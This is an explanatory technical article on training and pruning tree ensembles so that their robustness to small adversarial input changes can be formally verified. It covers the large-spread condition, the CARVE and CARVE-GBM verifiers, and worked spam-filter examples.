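# Training and pruning tree ensembles so that they can be formally verified

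## Tree ensembles, robustness and why checking them is hard

A tree ensemble combines the outputs of a set of decision trees into one prediction. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees, the familiar kinds, are standard tools for tabular data, where each input is a row of features, such as a loan application, a network connection or an email reduced to a few hundred counts. Some of these uses have adversaries. A spammer, for example, will adjust a message until it gets past the filter, and the adjustment may be tiny.

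Formal verification of a tree ensemble means proving that no change to a given input below a stated size would alter the ensemble's prediction. For an arbitrary ensemble, the proof can take exponential time. Most research has been on faster proof programs. A smaller body of work is on training or pruning the ensemble instead, so that the proof becomes easy.

### Trees, votes and scores

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. Each internal node holds one test of the form "is feature f at most v?", where v is the node's threshold. For example, a toy spam filter might use two features of a message, the number of links and the number of words in capitals. It first tests whether there are at most 10 links. If so, it tests whether there are at most 5 words in capitals; if not, it tests whether there are at most 8. After two tests, every message reaches one of four end points,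 called leaves, each labelled spam or legitimate. A message with 13 links and 9 words in capitals fails both tests and reaches a leaf labelled spam.

Training algorithms grow such a tree from the root down. They pick the threshold that best separates the classes in the full training set, split the data at that threshold, and repeat the procedure on each part.

In a majority-vote ensemble, each tree votes for a class and the class with the most votes wins. An odd number of trees rules out ties between two classes. In a boosted ensemble, the leaves hold numerical scores instead of classes, and the ensemble adds up one score per tree and compares the total with a cut-off. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe boosted trees as being trained one after another, each compensating for the errors of those before it. Some random forest implementations count votes, while others average scores.

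### Evasion attacks and robustness

An evasion attack is a small change to an input, made after training, that causes a wrong prediction. "Small" needs a number and a way of measuring. The number is the perturbation budget k, the largest change the attacker may make, and the measure is a norm. The L0 norm counts the features changed, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ takes the largest single change. For the message with 13 links and 9 capitalised words, the cheapest routes into the four leaves of the toy filter are these:

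| Leaf | Links | Capitalised words | Class | Smallest change needed | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | at most 10 | at most 5 | legitimate | 3 links and 4 capitalised words fewer | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| B | at most 10 | more than 5 | spam | 3 links fewer | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | more than 10 | at most 8 | legitimate | 1 capitalised word fewer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | more than 10 | more than 8 | spam | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

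With a budget of 4, an L∞ attacker can get the message into leaf A, but an L1 attacker cannot. The choice of norm therefore reflects an assumption about what the attacker can do. L0 suits an attacker who can change a few features by any amount, and L∞ suits one who can change every feature slightly.

A model is stable on an input if no change within the budget alters its prediction. Stability alone is not enough, because a filter that passes every message is also stable. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) therefore follows the usual convention and calls a model robust on an input only if it is stable and its prediction is correct. Robustness on a test set is the share of inputs on which the model is robust.

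That share can be far below the accuracy, and it can differ widely between models that are about equally accurate. Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, trained random forests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One forest of 25 trees classified 96.2% of the test images correctly but was robust on only 39.3% when an attacker could shift each pixel by one brightness level on a scale from 0 to 255. A boosted ensemble of 50 trees with nearly the same accuracy, 95.6%, was robust on 94.0% under the same attack. Boosting showed no such advantage on a second dataset, of electric motor currents. There the boosted models were robust on 14% to 30% of inputs and the random forests on 18% to 34%, although nearly all of these models were at least 97% accurate.

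Robustness in this sense is local. Each proof covers one input and its surroundings, and a test-set figure is a count of such proofs, so it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the test set. A user can run the check on a new input, but if its true class is unknown, the check can establish only stability.

### One tree is easy, several are not

A leaf is reachable if some change within the budget moves the input into it. A single tree can be checked by visiting the reachable leaves and looking at their classes. If the spammer has an L∞ budget of 3, leaves B, C and D are reachable for the message in the table. The tree is not robust for this message because C is marked legitimate, and putting one word in lower case is enough to reach it. With the same budget, a spam message with 13 links and 12 capitalised words cannot reach leaf C, which is 4 words away, or leaf A. It can reach only B and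 D, and both are marked spam, so this proves that the tree is robust for this message.

The method works because each leaf corresponds to a box (a range of permitted values for every feature), and the distance from a point to a box is easy to compute. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that for L∞ one walk through the tree is enough, and that it takes time proportional to the number of nodes. Calzavara and colleagues extended the linear-time walk to the other norms.

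For an ensemble of several trees, running this check on each tree and counting how many an attacker can fool can give the wrong answer, as a three-tree example from Calzavara and colleagues shows. The input has the value 11 on some feature, and an attacker with a budget of 2 can move it anywhere from 9 to 13. The first tree votes correctly only above its threshold of 10, so lowering the value to 9 fools it. The second votes correctly only at or below its threshold of 12, so raising the value to 13 fools it. The third, with a threshold of 17, is correct over the whole range.

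To change the majority vote, an attacker would have to fool two of the three trees with the same value. That value would have to be both at most 10 and more than 12, which is impossible. At least two trees therefore vote correctly whatever value the attacker chooses, so the ensemble is robust.

A verifier must check both which trees are vulnerable and which attacks on them can be combined in a single change to the input. Whether attacks can be combined depends on how the trees' thresholds interleave on every feature they share, and the number of leaf combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees. The same problem affects boosted ensembles. Adding up each tree's worst reachable score gives a safe limit on the damage, but those scores may require incompatible changes to the input, which makes the limit too pessimistic.

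### The NP-completeness result

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that, for ensembles that add up scores, deciding whether any input gets a positive total is NP-complete. A proposed input is quick to check, but an algorithm that quickly settled the question for every ensemble would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have resisted decades of work. Finding the smallest successful attack is at least as hard, whatever norm is used to measure its size, because it contains this question as a subproblem.

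The proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into trees. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a, or not b, or c", and the task is to find true-or-false values for the variables that make every clause true. Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true when its value is above 0.5. Each clause becomes a small tree that tests its three variables, and exactly one path through that tree corresponds to the clause being false.

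Suppose there are 13 clauses. The leaf at the end of each tree's "false" path gets the score −13, and every other leaf gets +1. An input that satisfies all the clauses scores 13, while one that violates any clause scores at most −13 + 12 = −1. Some input therefore has a positive score exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast way to search ensembles for such an input would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

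This result concerns the worst case over all ensembles, including ones built to encode logic puzzles. Kantchelian and colleagues note that ensembles produced by ordinary training may be easy to check in practice. In their experiments, a commercial solver could handle a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. They then trained a second ensemble of 1,000 somewhat deeper trees, using more than 11 million adversarial examples, and on this one the solver was still searching after a day on a six-core machine. The second model was much harder to attack than the first under L0, though easier under the other three norms. Training for robustness is evidently different from training for easy verification, and here it seems to have made verification harder.

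In the worst case, checking whether any attack fits within a fixed budget is about as hard as finding the smallest attack. This is because, as Chen and colleagues point out, repeating the check with larger and smaller budgets quickly narrows down the size of the smallest attack. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) describes the fixed-budget check as potentially much easier, and for a given input it may well be.

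In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study how hard it is to find the smallest number of features that must change to flip a prediction. The problem remains NP-hard even if every tree has a small constant size, a result they credit, for majority votes, to earlier work by Ordyniak and colleagues. If the number of trees is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, although the exponent may rise with that number. Using fewer trees can therefore make the problem easier, but making the trees smaller does not help in general.

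### Verifiers and what they report

Some verifiers use a general-purpose solver. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the problem as an integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each test, a variable for each leaf, and constraints that keep them consistent. For example, "at most 10" cannot be true while "at most 12" is false for the same feature. The solver looks for the smallest change to the input that flips the prediction.

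Chen and colleagues turned the problem into a graph search. Every reachable leaf is a point in the graph, and a line joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, the whole group has a region in common. A set of mutually joined leaves, one from each tree, is therefore a combination that some real input produces, and the verifier searches these sets for one with a bad total. Even if it is stopped early, their method gives a guaranteed minimum for the size of a successful attack. On a boosted model of 200 trees, it took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for integer programming. The Veritas algorithm, from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* by Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), uses a heuristic to search the same kind of graph. It maintains an upper and a lower bound on the highest score an attacker can reach, and both tighten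 as it runs.

Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, runs the model on a whole region of inputs at once. Ranzato and Zanella built the verifier SILVA on it. SILVA starts with the box of all permitted changes and works out which classes the ensemble could give somewhere inside. If only the original class is possible, the proof is finished. If the original class is impossible in some part of the box, every input in that part is an attack. Otherwise SILVA cuts the undecided boxes along the leaves of the next tree and repeats the check. In effect this stacks each tree onto the leaves of the one before, and *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) attributes SILVA's need for so many optimisations to the resulting explosion in the number of leaves. SILVA's answer is exact under L∞ because the permitted changes form an exact box. Under L1 or L2 they do not, so SILVA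 may consider changes that the attacker is not allowed to make.

An exact verifier, given enough time, correctly determines whether the model is robust on an input. An approximate verifier's proofs of robustness are also valid, but it may flag a robust input as vulnerable. The per-tree count in the example with thresholds 10 and 12 was an approximate check, and it gave a false alarm.

The condition "given enough time" matters in practice because test sets have thousands of inputs and experimenters set a time limit for each. Calzavara and colleagues ran SILVA on a random forest of 101 trees, again separating 2s from 6s, with a limit of one second per image. It left 434 of roughly 4,200 images undecided, so they report the forest's robustness as 0.67 ± 0.05. The lower end of that range counts every undecided image as a failure and the upper end counts every one as a success. The true value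 could lie anywhere between them, and the ± 0.05 is not a statistical margin of error. A limit of three minutes per image left 166 undecided, and a limit of ten minutes left the same number. Other authors count timeouts as failures and publish only the lower end, which makes a robust model that is slow to verify look fragile.

### A better verifier or an easier model

Faster verifiers can check more ensembles, but verification is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, some ensembles will always be impractical to verify. The alternative is to choose ensembles that are practical to verify.

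The idea had a precedent in neural networks. The exact verifiers of the time struggled with ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the permitted changes to an input can push a unit's value to either side of zero, the verifier has to consider both cases, and the cases multiply with each such unit. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a training penalty for units that could switch in this way. They also pushed many weights to zero, which leaves the solver fewer variables.

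For a network with ordinary adversarial training, the verifier proved robustness on 19% of a sample of 100 MNIST images, with an hour allowed for each. With sparser weights alone, it proved robustness on 89% of the full test set, with two minutes allowed for each image, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%. Adding the penalty on switching units made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. Other researchers later trained networks on interval bounds (Gowal and colleagues, 2018), pruned networks before verifying them (Guidotti and colleagues, 2020) and used binarized networks (Jia and Rinard, 2020).

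Calzavara and colleagues cite this work as a forerunner but note that its gains for neural networks are empirical, with no theorem guaranteeing that the next network will verify quickly. They wanted such a guarantee for trees. Their approach, which they call verifiable learning, restricts training to a class of models that a program can verify efficiently. The class they found is the large-spread ensemble, in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, so a clash like the one between 10 and 12 cannot occur.

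## The large-spread condition and how it makes majority-vote ensembles easy to verify

The spread of an ensemble is the smallest distance between two thresholds that test the same feature in different trees. Calzavara and colleagues write it as ψp(T), the p-spread of ensemble T, because they measure the distance in the attacker's own norm, Lp. The ensemble is large-spread for an attacker with budget k if

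ψp(T) > 2k.

In the earlier three-tree example, the thresholds on the shared feature were 10, 12 and 17. The distances between them are 2, 5 and 7, so the spread is 2. The spread must exceed 4 for an attacker with a budget of 2, so this ensemble is not large-spread for that attacker, though it is for any budget below 1. Moving the thresholds to 10, 14.5 and 19 would raise the spread to 4.5, which is enough for a budget of 2.

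The condition applies only to pairs of thresholds from different trees. A single tree may test a feature at 10 and again at 10.5, because the walk through one tree works for any arrangement of that tree's thresholds.

Slides from a conference talk by Calzavara and colleagues give a slightly looser condition, "at least 2k". Under L1, L2 and L∞ the difference is harmless because a value equal to a test's threshold passes the test. For example, with thresholds of 10 and 14, a budget of 2 and an input value of 12, the attacker can change the first test's outcome by lowering the value to 10, but raising it to 14 doesn't change the second test's outcome.

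### Why attacks on different trees do not interfere

Under L1, L2 or L∞, an attacker with budget k can change a feature's value by at most k in either direction, so all the thresholds the value can cross lie in an interval 2k wide. In a large-spread ensemble, thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart. For each feature, the attacker can therefore move the value across thresholds from at most one tree.

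The thresholds 12 and 17 in the example are already far enough apart to show this. With a budget of 2, an attacker can cross only 12 from a starting value of 14, only 17 from 16, and neither from 15. No starting value lets the attacker cross both trees' thresholds.

The smallest attacks on two different trees therefore never change the same feature. The smallest attack on a tree moves a feature only as far as it must to cross one of that tree's thresholds. If the smallest attacks on two trees both changed feature f, the input's value for f would be within k of a threshold in each tree. Those two thresholds would be at most 2k apart, which the large-spread condition rules out.

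Such attacks can also be combined. Suppose one change to the input makes tree 1 vote wrongly, another makes tree 2 vote wrongly, and the attacker makes both changes at once. The features moved for tree 2 cross no threshold in tree 1, so tree 1 follows the same path as under its own attack alone, and the same holds for tree 2. Both trees therefore vote wrongly, as long as the combined change fits within the budget.

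Adding the two attacks together fails for the thresholds 10 and 12, because one attack lowers the feature by 1 and the other raises it by slightly more than 1. The changes almost cancel out, so both trees still vote correctly.

Conversely, any attack that fools several trees at once splits into separate attacks, one for each tree. The attack on a given tree consists of the feature changes that alter the outcome of a test on the altered input's path through that tree. Those changes alone are enough to fool the tree, and they cross no threshold in any other tree, so each fooled tree has its own set of features. Any remaining changes have no effect on these trees, so the attack doesn't need them.

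The large-spread condition rules out conflicts between attacks on different trees, so a verifier only has to check whether the attacker can carry out enough separate attacks at once, within the allowed perturbation, to change the majority vote. The condition does not make any single tree harder to fool, and it removes the protection that such conflicts can give ordinary ensembles.

This does not contradict the NP-completeness result of Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph. Their proof encodes a 3-SAT formula in trees that all test at 0.5, so whenever a variable appears in two clauses, two trees test it at the same threshold and the spread is zero. A large-spread ensemble could encode only formulas in which no two clauses share a variable, and these are trivial to solve because each clause can be made true independently.

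### The cheapest flip in one tree

Calzavara and colleagues built a verifier on this separation and named it CARVE, for Compositional Robustness Verifier for tree Ensembles. It works with two classes and an odd number of trees, m, so a problem with more classes must first be split into several two-class problems. The ensemble must predict by majority vote, so CARVE doesn't apply to forests that average scores.

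CARVE first runs the ensemble on the unaltered input. If the prediction is wrong, the model is not robust on that input and the check ends. Otherwise, CARVE searches each tree for the smallest change to the input that makes the tree vote for the wrong class.

To find it, CARVE visits every node of the tree, keeping track of the box of inputs that lead to the current node and the distance from the input to that box. Each test narrows the box in only one feature, so only that feature's contribution to the distance can change.

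In the earlier toy spam filter example, the message has 13 links and 9 capitalised words, and we measure distance with the L2 norm. The distance is 0 at the root. The branch for "at most 10 links" is 3 links away, so the distance becomes 3. Below it, "at most 5 capitalised words" requires a change of 4 in the other feature, so leaf A is at distance √(3² + 4²) = 5. CARVE then steps back up, restores the earlier box and takes the branch for more than 5 capitalised words. The message already satisfies that test, so leaf B is at distance 3. CARVE handles the other half of the tree the same way. Of the two leaves marked legitimate, C is nearer, so the smallest change that flips the label has an L2 norm of 1.

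If a path tests the same feature twice, the new contribution has to replace the old one. Suppose a further test, "at most 7 links", split leaf A. The message is 6 links away from that range, where before it was 3 away. Each norm has its own rule for updating the distance:

- Under L2, CARVE subtracts the square of the old contribution and adds the square of the new one. The squared distance goes from 25 to 25 − 9 + 36 = 52, and the distance from 5 to about 7.2.
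- Under L1 it does the same without the squares, and the distance goes from 7 to 7 − 3 + 6 = 10.
- Under L∞ it takes the larger of the old distance and the new contribution, so the distance goes from 4 to 6. There is no need to subtract anything, because a feature's range can only narrow on the way down, and its contribution therefore never shrinks.
- Under L0 each feature that has to change counts as 1. The number of links already had to change, so the distance stays at 2.

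CARVE records a leaf's distance from the input only if the leaf has the wrong class and lies within the attack budget. The smallest recorded distance is how far the input must move to make that tree vote wrongly. This distance is 0 if the tree votes wrongly even without an attack, since the input is already in a wrong leaf. If a tree has no recorded distance, no attack within the budget can make it vote wrongly.

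### Combining the flips

To change a majority vote among m trees, an attacker needs (m + 1)/2 wrong votes. If fewer trees than that can be flipped by a change of size at most k, the ensemble is robust. Otherwise, CARVE sorts the trees by the size of the smallest change that flips each one, takes the first (m + 1)/2 and computes the size of the combined change that flips them all. The ensemble is robust exactly when this combined size exceeds k.

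The attacker does best by flipping the trees that need the smallest perturbations, because all votes count the same. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* that this is no longer true when trees contribute scores, since flipping a tree that needs only a small perturbation may barely change the total.

The norm determines how to combine the sizes of the changes that flip individual trees. Suppose an ensemble of five trees has a spread above 1.2, as the condition requires for a budget of 0.6, and all five trees vote correctly on some input. Three of them can be flipped by moving one feature each, by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the other two are safe. Because each flip moves only one feature, its size is the same under L1, L2 and L∞. The attacker needs three wrong votes, so must make all three flips.

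If one of the two safe trees instead votes wrongly before any perturbation, the ensemble is still correct by four votes to one. However, the three smallest perturbations needed to make individual trees vote wrongly are now 0, 0.3 and 0.4.

| Norm | Rule for combining costs | Costs 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 | Costs 0, 0.3 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Largest cost | 0.5, attack succeeds | 0.4, attack succeeds |
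| L2 | Square root of the sum of squares | 0.71, attack fails | 0.5, attack succeeds |
| L1 | Sum | 1.2, attack fails | 0.7, attack fails |

The L∞ attacker can use the full budget on every feature, whereas the L1 attacker must divide it among them. Under L2, the attacker in the original case can make any one of the three flips within the budget, but not all three together. A verifier that only counted vulnerable trees would raise a false alarm in that case.

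Under L∞, the size of a combined perturbation is the size of its largest part. If each flip needs a perturbation of at most k, all the flips together also need at most k, so an attack exists exactly when a majority of the trees are individually vulnerable. The simple count that gave the wrong answer for the thresholds 10 and 12 is therefore exact for a large-spread ensemble, and the sorting step does not change the result.

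Calzavara and colleagues prove that CARVE's answer is exact for large-spread ensembles under every norm they consider (L0, L∞, and Lp for any positive whole number p). If the combined size of the individual changes is within the budget k, adding them together gives a real attack, so CARVE raises no false alarms. Conversely, any attack that changes the vote must fool some group of (m + 1)/2 trees, and it splits into separate attacks on those trees. Each part is at least as large as the smallest change that flips its tree, so the whole attack is at least as large as the combination CARVE computed. If that combination exceeds k, no attack is within the budget.

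### Running time

The earlier paper *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (2020) extended an existing verification algorithm for L∞ to general Lp norms. Calzavara and colleagues credit it with a check for a single tree that takes O(nd) time, where n is the number of nodes and d the number of features. In their account, the factor d comes from storing a complete box, with d ranges, at each node. The check then computes a change with d components at each leaf.

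CARVE avoids both inefficiencies. It keeps one box for the whole walk, stored in a hash table with entries only for features that the current path has tested. Any feature without an entry has an unlimited range. At each step down, CARVE changes one entry and updates one number, then restores both on the way back up. Each node therefore takes constant time, and a tree takes O(n) time.

CARVE also avoids the factor d when it combines the trees, because the attacks on different trees change different features. It can compute the size of the combined change from the sizes of the individual attacks, without adding vectors with d components or tracking which features each attack changes. Under L2, for example, the squared size of the combined change is the sum of the squared changes over all features. Grouping these terms by tree gives the squared size of each tree's attack, so the total is the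 sum of those squares.

Walking through all the trees takes O(N) time, where N is the total number of nodes in the ensemble. Sorting the m costs takes O(m log m), and combining the smallest ones takes O(m). The total is O(N + m log m), compared with O(Nd + m log m) for the version that works with vectors.

For example, an ensemble of 101 trees of depth 6 for images with 784 pixels has at most 127 nodes per tree, so N is at most 12,827, and m log m is about 670. N times d would be roughly 10 million. There can be as many as 64 to the power of 101, or about 10 to the power of 182, ways to pick one leaf from each tree. In an arbitrary ensemble, usually far fewer of these combinations can be produced by some input, but no known method is guaranteed to avoid exponential growth. For a large-spread ensemble, the verification time on every input is bounded in advance.

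### How the guarantee depends on the budget

The training algorithm takes k as an input because k determines how far apart the thresholds must be, so the user must choose how strong an attacker to guard against before training. CARVE is exact for every budget below half the trained ensemble's actual spread, which includes k and all smaller budgets. To check a larger budget, the user must retrain with wider gaps between thresholds or use a general verifier such as SILVA.

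CARVE assumes that the ensemble is large-spread, and it can wrongly declare an input robust when the ensemble is not. Suppose three trees all test the same feature at 10 and vote correctly only above it. The input value is 11 and the perturbation budget is 1.2. Flipping each tree's vote requires lowering the feature by 1. CARVE would count this change twice and calculate that two wrong votes require a perturbation of 2 under L1 or about 1.41 under L2. Both exceed the budget, so the verdict would be "robust", even though lowering the feature by 1 makes all three trees vote incorrectly.

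This error cannot happen under L∞. An attack that fools a majority of the trees must fool each of them within the budget, so counting the vulnerable trees always detects it. Outside the large-spread class, CARVE can therefore give false alarms under L∞ but no false proofs. Under the other norms its proofs become unreliable, so the spread is worth checking before relying on the result. Comparing every pair of thresholds is enough, but sorting the thresholds on each feature is quicker, because the closest thresholds from different trees are always neighbours in the sorted list.

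### How it depends on the norm

The training algorithm also takes the norm as an input, but the large-spread condition is the same for L1, L2 and L∞ because the distance between two thresholds is the difference between two numbers, which is equal under all three. An ensemble that is large-spread for one norm is therefore large-spread for the others at the same budget. Calzavara and colleagues relied on this in their experiments when they trained ensembles for L∞ and verified the same ensembles under L1 and L2. The verdict on a given input can still differ between norms, as the five-tree example shows.

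Under L0, unlike other norms, the large-spread condition can hold only if no two trees test the same feature. The L0 distance between two thresholds is at most 1, since it is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not, but even the smallest useful budget, one feature, requires a distance greater than 2. An L0 attacker can change a feature by any amount, and so can reach every threshold on it, however far apart the thresholds are.

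The experiments in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* are consistent with the L0 budget having no effect on the large-spread condition. On all three datasets, large-spread ensembles trained for L0 had the same accuracy whether the budget was one, two or three features. This is weak evidence, since accuracy did not vary with the budget under L∞ either. The definition itself gives a stronger reason to believe that the L0 budget has no effect.

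Requiring trees to share no features is a severe restriction. With 101 trees and the 254 features of Webspam, a spam-detection dataset that both papers use, each tree would have an average of about 2.5 features. In return, the ensemble has a guarantee that needs almost no computation. An attacker who changes k features can affect at most k trees, so a correct prediction is safe whenever the winning class leads by more than 2k votes. If the attacker can change three features, a vote of 54 to 47 is safe, because the worst attack would reduce it to 51 to 50. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) had already used the same principle. It trained the members of an ensemble on separate groups of features so that an attacker could not affect a majority of them.

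The restriction is milder if the attacker can change only certain features. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* includes a test on Twitter spam in which the attacker may alter only features that are easy to manipulate. The L0 condition then applies only to those features, and the trees can share all the others.

### What the condition rules out unnecessarily

Large spread is sufficient for fast verification, but it is not necessary on every input. The definition compares thresholds without regard to the values in the data. For example, trees normally split a binary feature (0 or 1) at 0.5. If two trees both use that feature, their spread is zero and the ensemble fails the condition for every budget, even an L∞ budget of 0.1, which could never push a 0 or a 1 past the threshold.

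The condition limits how many trees can use the same numerical feature. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1. The largest budget that Calzavara and colleagues tried on images was 0.015, which requires gaps of more than 0.03, so at most 34 trees can test the feature. With a budget of 0.1, the limit is five. Ordinary forests tend to test their most informative features in many trees, often at nearly the same thresholds, so a large-spread ensemble needs its own training method.

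## Verifying large-spread boosted ensembles

CARVE's sorting step does not work for boosted ensembles, because the attacks that need the smallest perturbations may not be the ones that change the total score most. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025), Calzavara and colleagues replace the sorting step with an optimisation problem. They solve it in linear time for L∞ and state that it is NP-hard for L0, L1, L2 and every higher whole-number norm. The hardness claim is correct for L1 but wrong for L0. For L2 and above, the claim is correct but the printed proof is flawed.

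### Adversarial gain

The paper's example is a tree with the same three tests as the toy spam filter, but with scores in its leaves. An input has the values 9.1 and 0.1, and its true class is negative. Higher scores favour the positive class, so the attacker wants to raise the score. The example assumes, for simplicity, that the attacker changes features in steps of 0.1.

| First feature | Second feature | Score | Smallest change needed | L1 cost | Rise in score |
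|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 10 | at most 5 | 0.2 | none | 0 | 0 |
| at most 10 | more than 5 | 0.8 | add 5 to the second | 5 | 0.6 |
| more than 10 | at most 8 | 0.3 | add 1 to the first | 1 | 0.1 |
| more than 10 | more than 8 | 0.6 | add 1 to the first and 8 to the second | 9 | 0.4 |

The leaf with score 0.6 is never worth choosing, because the leaf with score 0.8 is both closer and higher. The choice between 0.8 and 0.3 is less obvious. Moving to 0.8 has six times the effect but uses five times as much of the perturbation budget. If the rest of the ensemble is already close to the cut-off, moving to 0.3 may be enough, and it leaves more of the budget for other trees.

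The last column is the adversarial gain, which is how far the attacker moves the score towards the wrong class by pushing the input into that leaf. If the input originally reaches a leaf with score s₀ and the new leaf has score s, the gain is s − s₀ when the true class is negative and s₀ − s when it is positive. A leaf can have a negative gain, in which case the attacker leaves that tree alone.

### The attacker's best plan

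For each tree i and each reachable leaf j in it, let Gᵢⱼ be the gain and δᵢⱼ the smallest change that pushes the input into the leaf. A variable zᵢⱼ is 1 if the attacker uses that leaf and 0 if not. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise Σ zᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ

subject to ‖Σ zᵢⱼ δᵢⱼ‖p ≤ k, and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every tree i.

The first constraint keeps the combined change within the budget. The second allows at most one leaf per tree, since an input can reach only one.

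This formulation is correct only because the ensemble is large-spread, which lets the attacker combine changes aimed at different trees and get the full gain from each.

Let Γ be the greatest total gain, and let s be the total score of an unaltered input that the ensemble classifies correctly. An input of the positive class is robust exactly when s − Γ is at or above the cut-off, and an input of the negative class is robust exactly when s + Γ is below it.

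Many boosted models convert the total to a probability with a function such as the logistic curve. This doesn't affect the method as long as the function is increasing. With the logistic curve, for example, a cut-off of 0.5 on the probability is the same as a cut-off of 0 on the total.

Calzavara and colleagues describe two versions of the verifier. The basic version builds the best combined change, applies it to the input and runs the ensemble again. This takes R + O(dN) time, where R is the time to solve the optimisation problem, d is the number of features and N is the number of nodes. The efficient version needs only the number Γ and takes R + O(N). The basic version is slower, but it also produces a working evasion attack that the user can inspect whenever an input is not robust. They implemented the efficient version in C++ as CARVE-GBM, which reads models trained with LightGBM, a widely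 used boosting library.

The method does not depend on how the trees were trained. A forest that averages scores is equivalent to one that adds them, with a different cut-off, so the method also covers large-spread forests of this kind, which CARVE cannot handle. Majority voting is the special case in which each leaf scores +1 or −1. Every flipped vote then has a gain of 2, so the best flips are always the ones that need the smallest perturbations, and the optimisation reduces to CARVE's sorting.

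Like CARVE, CARVE-GBM handles only two classes. The conference reviewers raised this as a concern because the experiments do not show how well the approach works when a problem with more classes is split into two-class problems.

### L∞: the best leaf in every tree

Under L∞, as with majority votes, attacks on different trees that each stay within the budget also stay within it when combined. The attacker can therefore choose the reachable leaf with the greatest gain in every tree at once.

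The verifier finds these leaves during the same walk that computes the distances, so the whole check takes O(N) time. It does not need CARVE's sorting step.

In a large-spread boosted ensemble under L∞, the sum of each tree's worst reachable score is the ensemble's true worst case. In an ordinary boosted ensemble, this sum is only a pessimistic bound. In *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this loose bound during training because computing the true worst case after each new tree would have been too slow.

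### A knapsack table for the other norms

Under the other norms, attacks on different trees share one budget. The attacker's problem is then a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pick items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The items are leaves, their values are gains, their weights are costs, and the limit is the attacker's budget. The only added constraint is that the attacker may pick at most one leaf from each tree.

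Under L0, a leaf's cost is the number of features that have to change, and the costs for different trees add up. CARVE-GBM fills in a table M with one row per tree and one column for each budget from 0 to k. The entry M[i, q] is the greatest gain available from the first i trees with a budget of q. Row 0 contains only zeros because no trees are available yet. Each later entry is the largest of these values:

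- M[i − 1, q], if the attacker leaves tree i alone;
- M[i − 1, q − c] + G, for each reachable leaf of tree i with cost c ≤ q and gain G.

The bottom right entry is Γ. The table can be built one tree at a time because attacking the next tree never changes the gains from earlier ones.

The same table works for L1 when the costs are whole numbers. Suppose that an ensemble of three trees gives an input a total score of 0.6, the cut-off is 0, and the positive prediction is correct. An attacker with an L1 budget of 3 has these options:

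| Tree | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3 |
| B, first leaf | 0.3 | 1 |
| B, second leaf | 0.4 | 2 |
| C | 0.35 | 2 |

The verifier fills in the table row by row:

| Trees considered | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.65 |

For the last entry, leaving C alone would give 0.5. Attacking C uses 2 units of the budget and leaves 1, for which the row above gives 0.3, so the total gain is 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. The score falls to −0.05, and the input is not robust.

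Simpler strategies can miss this attack. Tree A offers the largest single gain, but it uses the whole budget and leaves the score at 0.1. Taking B's better leaf is also a mistake, because the remaining budget of 1 is too small for C.

Picking leaves in order of the perturbation they require, smallest first, happens to work here, but it would fail with slightly different numbers. If C's gain were only 0.15, the leaves picked in B and C would gain 0.45 together, less than the 0.5 from A alone. With a starting score of 0.48, only the attack on A would succeed.

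If each of these leaves requires changing just one feature, an L∞ attacker with the same budget could reach the best leaf in all three trees, for a total gain of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.35 = 1.25.

For L0, Calzavara and colleagues give a running time of O(m·k·2^D), where m is the number of trees and D is the depth of the deepest one. The factor 2^D is the maximum number of leaves in a tree of depth D.

### Distances that are not whole numbers

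Under L1, L2 and higher norms, the p-th powers of the distances add up across trees, so the table for L2 uses squared distances and a limit of k². These values are rarely whole numbers, but the table's columns require whole numbers. Multiplying all the values by a large enough power of ten removes the decimals.

Suppose a leaf is 0.0137 away and the budget is 0.015. Under L1, multiplying by 10⁴ gives a scaled distance of 137 and a limit of 150. Under L2, the squares are 0.00018769 and 0.000225, so the factor must be 10⁸ and the limit becomes 22,500. Squaring doubles the number of decimal places, and each additional place makes the table ten times wider. The running time is O(m·K·2^D), where K is the scaled limit. If the thresholds have the 16 or so significant digits that computers normally store, an exact table is infeasible.

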